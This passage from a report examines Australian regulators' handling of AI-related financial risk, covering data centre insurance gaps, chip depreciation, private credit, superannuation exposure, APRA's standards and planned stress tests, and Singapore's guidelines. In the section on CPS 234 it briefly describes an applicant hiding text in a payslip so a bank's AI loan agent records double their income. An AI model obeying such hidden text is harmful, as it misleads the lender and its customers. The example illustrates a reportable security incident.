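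Suppose the vehicle that owns the A$12 billion campus has borrowed A$9 billion, and its owners have put in the other A$3 billion. If the worst fire happens soon after opening, when the vehicle has only A$2.5 billion of cover, the uninsured loss is A$2.3 billion. The owners lose most of their investment, but the lenders can still expect to get their money back. If the vehicle had borrowed A$11 billion and its owners had put in only A$1 billion, the same fire would use up the owners' money and leave the lenders A$1.3 billion short. A shortage of insurance is much more dangerous when a project carries a lot of debt.

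Off-balance-sheet finance probably adds to the demand for insurance as well. If the worst fire has a one in 2,000 chance in a given year, the missing A$2.3 billion of cover represents an average loss of only A$1.15 million a year. A technology company that earns tens of billions in profit could sensibly carry that risk itself, but a single fire could bankrupt a vehicle that owns only one campus. More campuses therefore need outside cover as they move into such vehicles.

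When the broker can't find enough insurance, lenders may lend less, charge higher interest, release the money one building at a time, or ask the technology company to guarantee the uninsured part. Each of these makes the project slower or more expensive, and a developer with little money of its own might have to abandon it. Lenders competing for business may instead accept the lower insurance limit and carry the risk themselves. For a regulator, this could be the worst outcome, particularly if the lenders haven't worked out how much they could lose.

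### Losses that insurance does not cover

Investors can lose a great deal of money even on a fully insured campus, because a property policy does not pay if the tenant leaves or nobody wants the computing power.

The equipment also loses value faster than the debt is repaid. *Центробанк Австралии увидел угрозу финансового пузыря вокруг ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, reports that the RBA raised this problem in October. Investors finance buildings and power supplies over decades, but a new generation of chips can sharply reduce the value of the old ones within a few years. Suppose A$7 billion of the campus's value is in chips that become worthless over five years, and the other A$5 billion is in buildings and power equipment that hold their value. The vehicle repays its A$9 billion loan in equal amounts over 15 years.

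| Years after opening | Value of the campus | Debt remaining | Value minus debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A$12.0 billion | A$9.0 billion | A$3.0 billion |
| 2 | A$9.2 billion | A$7.8 billion | A$1.4 billion |
| 4 | A$6.4 billion | A$6.6 billion | –A$0.2 billion |
| 5 | A$5.0 billion | A$6.0 billion | –A$1.0 billion |

If the tenant leaves when its lease ends after five years, the lenders will lose A$1 billion even if they sell everything for its full value. They can protect themselves by demanding faster repayment. A five-year loan would keep the debt below the campus's value, but the vehicle would have to repay A$1.8 billion a year instead of A$600 million, so it would need much more rent.

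The rent ultimately depends on demand for AI, and part of that demand comes from customers whose suppliers help to fund them. A chipmaker might invest in an AI developer that uses the money to rent computing power from a cloud company, which then buys the chipmaker's chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund, describes a review of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about US$300 billion of equity and US$650 billion of debt in exchange for US$1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, or about 68 cents of financing for every dollar of promised revenue. The developers also have paying customers and will spend the money over many years, so this doesn't mean that 68 per cent of the revenue is artificial. But if a developer failed, its supplier could lose both a customer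 and an investment.

The European Central Bank has the same concern. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, noted that circular financing made it hard to gauge the real demand for AI, and that share prices depended on very ambitious earnings expectations. The RBA did not claim that a bubble had formed and, according to Российская газета, acknowledged that AI could raise productivity substantially and that the largest technology companies' revenues were still growing. It warned that AI could be profitable and still fall short of the earnings investors have already paid for.

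### How losses could reach Australia

Australian banks can lend to data centre projects directly, or they can lend to investment funds that lend to those projects, which is known as funds finance. In its May Outlook, APRA reported that banks' appetite for international funds finance had increased. These loans are safer because the fund's investors normally lose money before the bank does, but lending through a fund also makes it harder for the bank to know how exposed it is to AI.

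Private credit is still small in Australia. APRA estimated it at around A$200 billion, about 3 per cent of the size of the banking system. If a tenth of that had gone to data centres and lenders lost half of that tenth, the loss would be A$10 billion, or about 0.15 per cent of the banking system's size, and much of it would fall on investors outside the banks. Owens reported from the November Outlook that private credit was under strain, but this followed a developer's collapse, so it does not show that AI loans were going bad.

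The RBA also considered the sector's size reassuring. In its March *Financial Stability Review* (2026), it found that non-bank lending was growing faster than bank lending, but that lending standards had not materially weakened overall. In October, in its *Release of Financial Stability Review* (2026), it again judged that the lenders' small size contained the risk. This is a good argument about domestic lenders, but it has little bearing on Australian money invested abroad.

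Overseas private credit could suffer whether AI disappoints or succeeds. If demand for computing falls short, lenders to data centres may lose money. If AI does very well, it may take customers from software companies, to which some American private credit firms have lent heavily. APRA noted in May that worries about this had already led more investors to ask for their money back. A fund that holds both kinds of loan is partly hedged, unlike one that specialises in software.

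Insurers can be exposed in two ways, because they cover data centres and also invest their customers' premiums. An insurer might cover a campus and also own bonds issued by the vehicle behind it. If the campus was underinsured and burned down, the insurer would pay a claim and might also lose money on the bonds. Overseas life insurers have been buying more private credit in search of higher returns. APRA was less concerned about Australian insurers. It thought they faced little risk of running short of cash because they invested traditionally and had access to reinsurance, but it was watching their holdings of unlisted assets.

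Superannuation funds have the most direct exposure, mainly through shares. APRA reported in May that a small group of technology companies made up around 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A A$100 billion fund with A$21 billion in American shares that follow the index would have about A$8.4 billion in those companies, and would lose A$4.2 billion if their share prices halved. Funds are also exposed through private market investments. Around half of these are international, though APRA did not say how much of that half is in data centres.

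In most superannuation accounts, members bear investment losses, and the trustee does not have to reimburse them. A 4.2 per cent fall would be unpleasant for someone about to retire, but younger members would have decades to recover. The fall would not bankrupt the fund in the way heavy loan losses can bankrupt a bank.

Banks could still be affected, because their funding costs would rise if superannuation funds sold bank debt in a hurry. APRA estimated that superannuation funds hold around 40 per cent of banks' short-term debt and equity, including holdings through other investment funds. A fund might need cash quickly after a fall in AI shares, for example if many members switched to safer options. It would probably sell bank debt first, which is easier to sell than a stake in a data centre. APRA's first stress test of the whole system found that superannuation funds could steady markets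 in a crisis, but sometimes made the damage worse.

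## What APRA can do with its existing powers, and whether that is enough

APRA licenses banks, insurers and superannuation trustees and sets binding standards for them, but it has little influence over the price of data centre insurance or American technology shares. None of its standards deals specifically with AI. In its April letter, APRA described its framework as principle-based and "technology and vendor agnostic", meaning that institutions have the same duties whatever tools they use and whoever supplies them.

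### General duties and AI-specific rules

A principle-based rule sets a result and lets the institution choose how to achieve it. "Test your models often enough to catch serious errors" is a principle, whereas "test your models every 30 days" prescribes a method. A technology-neutral rule covers a spreadsheet as well as an AI agent. A regulator can also write principles that apply only to AI.

With a neutral rule, APRA doesn't have to define AI, and a bank can't escape a duty by arguing that its software is merely statistics. But the bank can't learn from the rule what is unusual about AI, such as a supplier's ability to change a model's behaviour overnight.

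### How three standards apply to a loan agent

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to process personal loans. The agent reads payslips and bank statements, works out each applicant's income, approves loans of up to A$30,000 and passes larger applications to staff. It runs on an American developer's model, which the bank gets through an Australian software company.

CPS 220, the risk management standard, makes the board responsible for a framework that covers all the bank's material risks. (Superannuation trustees have a similar standard.) The board must approve a risk appetite statement, which might set a limit of 2 per cent on the share of the agent's loans that default within a year. Joe Longo, as chair of ASIC, similarly wanted every board to discuss the use of AI and "determine their risk appetite and policies", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *AI governance*. CPS 220 also requires the bank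 to have a risk team that is independent of the lending business and can challenge it. If the bank finds that its framework does not adequately address a material risk, it must tell APRA within 10 business days. Some institutions may have had to do this after reading the April letter.

CPS 230, the operational risk standard, took effect on 1 July 2025. Institutions must identify their critical operations and decide how long an interruption they can tolerate. The standard treats payments and deposit-taking as critical for a bank, and claims processing as critical for an insurer, unless the institution can justify otherwise. It does not list loan processing, but the bank can add it and APRA can require it to. The standard does, however, presume that a company providing credit assessment to a bank is a material service provider, so the bank would probably need a contract with the software company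 that covers audit access, subcontractors and termination, and lets APRA visit. If the bank treats loan processing as critical and sets a limit of 48 hours, it must notify APRA within 24 hours of an outage that exceeds the limit.

CPS 234, the 2019 information security standard, requires the bank to classify the agent and the applicants' records by sensitivity and importance, protect them accordingly and test the protection, including at suppliers. If an applicant hides text in a payslip that makes the agent record twice their actual income, the bank may have an information security incident, and must tell APRA within 72 hours if it is material. It has 10 business days to report a serious weakness that it can't fix promptly.

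The standards are less definite about gradual errors. Suppose the American developer updates its model in March, and the agent begins to overstate casual workers' incomes by 8 per cent. The service stays up and nobody has broken in, so the deadlines for outages and security incidents don't apply. CPS 230 requires the bank to test its controls, but only as often as the bank judges the risk to warrant. A bank that tests once a year could lend too much to casual workers for months while believing it was complying.

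In *APRA's AI governance wake-up call for financial services leaders*, the consultancy EY advises boards to prepare for such questions by asking whether their institution could show APRA proportionate controls, and evidence of them, under CPS 220 and CPS 230. This is a sensible exercise for the loan agent, because the bank would have to explain why it chose its testing interval to someone who might disagree.

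### The executives who answer for it

The Financial Accountability Regime, which APRA and ASIC administer together, adds duties for individuals. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and superannuation trustees since March 2025. Directors and senior executives must act with care and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain laws and problems that would threaten the institution's financial soundness.

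The regime has no separate role for AI, so responsibility for the loan agent might fall to the heads of lending, technology and risk. An executive who arranged monthly tests and acted on the results has probably taken reasonable steps, even if the agent later fails. An executive who approved the agent without monitoring it would find that harder to argue.

Institutions generally have to hold back at least 40 per cent of a senior executive's bonus for four years, and reduce it if the executive fails in these duties. On a bonus of A$500,000, that puts at least A$200,000 at risk. The regulators can also disqualify someone from such roles.

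APRA said in its August Corporate Plan that it and ASIC would propose simplifying this regime, with easier notifications and simpler accountability maps, the documents that show which executive is responsible for what. Executives would keep their duties, but the maps would be less useful for AI if simplifying them made it harder to see who is responsible for a system that several departments share.

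### From a letter to a penalty

APRA usually starts with guidance that does not create new legal duties, such as the April letter. Its supervisors then ask for evidence in meetings and reviews. If they find a serious weakness, APRA can require the institution to hire an independent reviewer, fix the problem by a set date, hold more capital or accept conditions on its licence. In the worst cases it can issue formal directions, seek penalties in court or act against individuals.

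APRA has used these powers after a technology failure. In 2022 hackers stole data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of the health insurer Medibank, and the following year APRA made Medibank hold an extra A$250 million of capital. If shareholders expect a return of 10 per cent and the money earns 4 per cent in safe investments, such a requirement costs A$15 million a year until APRA lifts it. That cost gives the board a reason to make sure the software is repaired.

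Courts can also enforce general duties over technology. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes a A$2.5 million outcome that ASIC won against the broker FIIG Securities for poor cyber security. ASIC relied on the general obligations of a financial services licence, so it didn't need a special cyber rule. However, the case did not involve AI, and the outcome came nearly three years after the 2023 attack on FIIG, a period in which AI models may change several times.

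In its release on the April letter, APRA (2026) said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". It left open in the letter whether it would need to change its policy later. Its language on enforcement was somewhat firmer by August, when it wrote in the Corporate Plan that it had a "strong appetite" for formal action against institutions or individuals, particularly where risks were material or cooperation was lacking. That statement covered all risks, not only AI, and the plan's list of policy changes does not include an AI standard. The most relevant item on the list is new governance requirements for boards and senior leaders, which APRA expects to take effect at the start of 2028.

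APRA does not appear to have changed this position in November. Wood said its concerns had grown, and Recamara said it would run a new kind of stress test, but neither creates a new duty for institutions. The Corporate Plan mentions no enforcement case over AI, and there is no sign of one since. APRA may still have acted privately, as supervisors often do.

APRA is using stronger tools on some other risks than on AI. It is making selected superannuation trustees appoint independent reviewers to examine how they value unlisted assets. It is also making certain larger institutions assess their own readiness for geopolitical shocks against its minimum expectations. For AI, APRA promises "more frequent and deeper engagement" in its plan and says institutions should be able to demonstrate how they manage the risk. APRA could require independent reviews of AI monitoring at the largest banks without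 writing new rules.

APRA would need enough skilled people to assess the results. Its budget for 2026–27 is A$278 million, 1 per cent less than the year before, and it expects its staff to fall from 907 to 900. Unless it becomes more efficient, it will therefore have to do less of its other work to supervise AI more. It hopes to become more efficient partly by using AI itself, but in August it was still developing its priority uses.

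### What stress tests measure

In a stress test, APRA or an institution estimates what a severe but plausible event would do to the institution's finances. APRA sometimes gives several institutions the same scenario, as it did in the 2024 and 2025 bank exercise. It also reviews the tests institutions run on themselves, and makes its own quick estimates when a shock such as the Middle East conflict occurs.

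Suppose a bank has A$48 billion of capital and A$400 billion of risk-weighted assets, which gives it a capital ratio of 12 per cent. The bank estimates that it would lose A$16 billion in a recession as severe as the one in APRA's exercise. Its ratio would then fall to 8 per cent, still above a minimum of 4.5 per cent.

The scenario then adds a cyber incident at a supplier, which stops the bank's payments for five days and costs A$500 million in repairs and compensation. The ratio falls only to about 7.9 per cent, so the bank passes easily, even though its customers could not pay for groceries during the outage. The test would detect that failure only if it compared the five days with the interruption the bank said it could tolerate under CPS 230.

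APRA's first system-wide stress test, in 2025, put more weight on how institutions affect one another. APRA says the four major banks and six large superannuation funds took part. The scenario combined heavy withdrawals by fund members with worse liquidity pressure than any large Australian bank had faced in 50 years, and APRA added a disruption at a material service provider. Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA publishes findings of inaugural system risk stress test* (2026) reports that the exercise exposed common dependencies and mismatched assumptions, and showed that a supplier's failure could limit how quickly institutions respond to a shortage of cash. For instance, a fund that can't use its trading system can't sell bonds to pay departing members.

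Mismatched assumptions could be just as serious with AI. Suppose three banks use the same AI provider to check payments for fraud, and all three plan to switch to the same backup if it fails. Each bank has successfully tested the switch on its own. If the backup provider has room for only one of them, two of the plans will fail when all three banks need it. A test in which all three switch at once would reveal this.

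### The 2027 test

Recamara reported that APRA's 2027 stress test will be its first to cover disruption from AI, but it isn't clear who will take part or what scenario it will use. The Corporate Plan says APRA will launch a new system-wide test in the 2026–27 financial year to study links between industries. This may be the same exercise, but the plan doesn't connect it with AI.

"AI-driven disruption" could refer to several quite different events:

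| Possible scenario | What the test could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A widely used AI provider fails | Whether institutions are counting on the same backup | Suppliers' suppliers that nobody has identified |
| Criminals use AI to attack several banks at once | How long services would be down and how much cash customers would withdraw | Whether the attackers could get in |
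| AI shares collapse | Losses at superannuation funds and the effect on banks' funding | Whether institutions control their own AI |
| AI replaces many workers | Loan losses as borrowers lose their incomes | Failures of the technology itself |

APRA's existing methods suit the last two scenarios best. Banks have decades of data on how unemployment and falling prices affect their losses, but hardly any on the failure of an AI provider. In the first two scenarios, participants would have to guess how long a repair takes or how many customers panic, and their guesses could determine the result.

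A stress test also cannot show how likely its scenario is. If APRA assumes a ten-day outage and every bank copes, that is evidence that banks could withstand one, but not of whether one will happen next year. Like the earlier exercises, it would be a poor test of governance, because a bank could survive a simulated outage without knowing that its loan agent overstates incomes.

The test could still be very useful if APRA asks participants to carry out part of their plans. A bank that has to process a day's loan applications without its agent will learn more than one that only estimates how long that would take.

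### The case against new AI rules

Supporters of the present approach can point out that APRA's standards already cover most of what could go wrong with the loan agent. A separate AI standard might repeat the same requirements in different words, and lawyers would argue about which version applied.

Specific rules also date quickly. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 might have dealt well with false answers but not covered agents that approve loans. APRA's new governance requirements will take effect about 20 months after the April letter. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, the length will grow about 19-fold over those 20 months, and a detailed technical rule on the same timetable could be out of date by the time it took effect. This objection is weaker for simple requirements, since an inventory of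 AI systems would have been useful in 2023 and will probably still be useful in 2028.

British authorities have taken a similar approach to APRA's on frontier AI and cyber security. The FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that relied on existing rules for operational resilience. The law firm DAC Beachcroft noted that the statement created no new rules, but told firms to expect closer scrutiny.

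Another concern is the staff time a new rule would require, which depends heavily on which AI products the regulator includes. Suppose a small mutual bank uses 60 products that contain some AI, and the rule requires a 25-hour assessment of each one every year. The assessments would take 1,500 hours a year, or most of one employee's time. If the rule covered only the six products that affect important decisions or critical operations, they would take 150 hours.

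APRA (2026) has promised to keep the overall burden broadly flat, so a costly AI standard would probably require savings elsewhere. Financial Standard's *APRA sharpens oversight, flags tech and geopolitical risks* reports that APRA also softened its operational risk requirements by granting exemptions after industry feedback, but insisted that institutions still manage outsourcing risks.

### The case for them

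The main argument for new rules is that institutions knew the general duties applied to AI and mostly failed to act on them. Rockman and colleagues argue that traditional risk frameworks "aren't built for the way AI behaves". APRA came close to conceding this in April, when it invited institutions to contact their supervisors if AI challenged their existing approaches.

Specific rules are also easier to enforce. If a standard requires a complete list of AI systems, a supervisor can ask for the list and compare it with what staff are using. If it requires controls proportionate to the risk, a bank can defend almost any choice, and APRA may need months to prove it wrong. A small fund without AI specialists might also prefer specific rules.

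However, the gap may have causes other than the style of APRA's rules. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI governance* describes reports by the communications regulator that found governance had also fallen behind AI adoption in telecommunications, media and interactive gambling. APRA doesn't regulate those industries, so its reliance on general principles can't explain their lag. A more specific rule also doesn't help much if institutions don't follow it properly. APRA's information security standard explicitly requires testing, but Smith reported in 2025, six years after the standard took effect, that many institutions were not doing it properly.

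It is also too early to say that CPS 230 has failed. APRA reviewed institutions' AI only months after the standard took effect, and institutions had until July 2026 at the latest to make existing supplier contracts comply. They may since have replaced some of the weak contracts APRA saw in late 2025.

### Singapore's approach

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has chosen to write AI-specific guidance. It published draft guidelines in November 2025 and was still consulting on them in May, according to APRA, so the final version may differ.

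Under the draft, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and institutions would keep an inventory of where they use AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The loan agent would probably rate highly on all three, because it makes decisions about customers, runs on a complex model and approves small loans without a person's involvement. A tool that summarises meetings would rate much lower and need fewer controls. The draft also covers data, fairness, human oversight, suppliers, testing, monitoring and changes to models, and would give institutions 12 months to adapt.

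Much of this resembles the expectations in APRA's April letter, but MAS explains them in more detail and gives institutions a method for deciding which systems need the most attention. MAS guidelines are not legally binding in themselves. An institution that departs from them does not face a fine for that alone, but MAS can consider this when assessing the institution's risk.

APRA could publish a practice guide on AI, as it already does for operational risk and information security. It could advise banks, for example, to retest a lending model after every supplier update, and it could revise the guide more easily than a binding standard. But institutions might treat the guide as a checklist. The Actuaries Institute and UTS report included a warning against what Martin called "tick-box governance". A bank could fill in an impact rating for every system without checking whether any of the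 systems worked.

Such a guide, backed by independent reviews and penalties where necessary, has a stronger case than a binding AI standard now. It would address the complaint that general duties are too vague, and it would cost small institutions less than a uniform rule. It would not solve the problem of shared suppliers, because every bank could follow it and still depend on the same AI company. To reduce that dependence, APRA would need better data on suppliers, which it plans to collect, and perhaps direct powers over them like those in Britain and the European Union.

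The case for binding rules would become much stronger if APRA repeated its 2025 review and found the same weaknesses. By then CPS 230 would be fully in effect and institutions would have had plenty of warning, including the April letter, so it would be hard to argue that they only needed more time.
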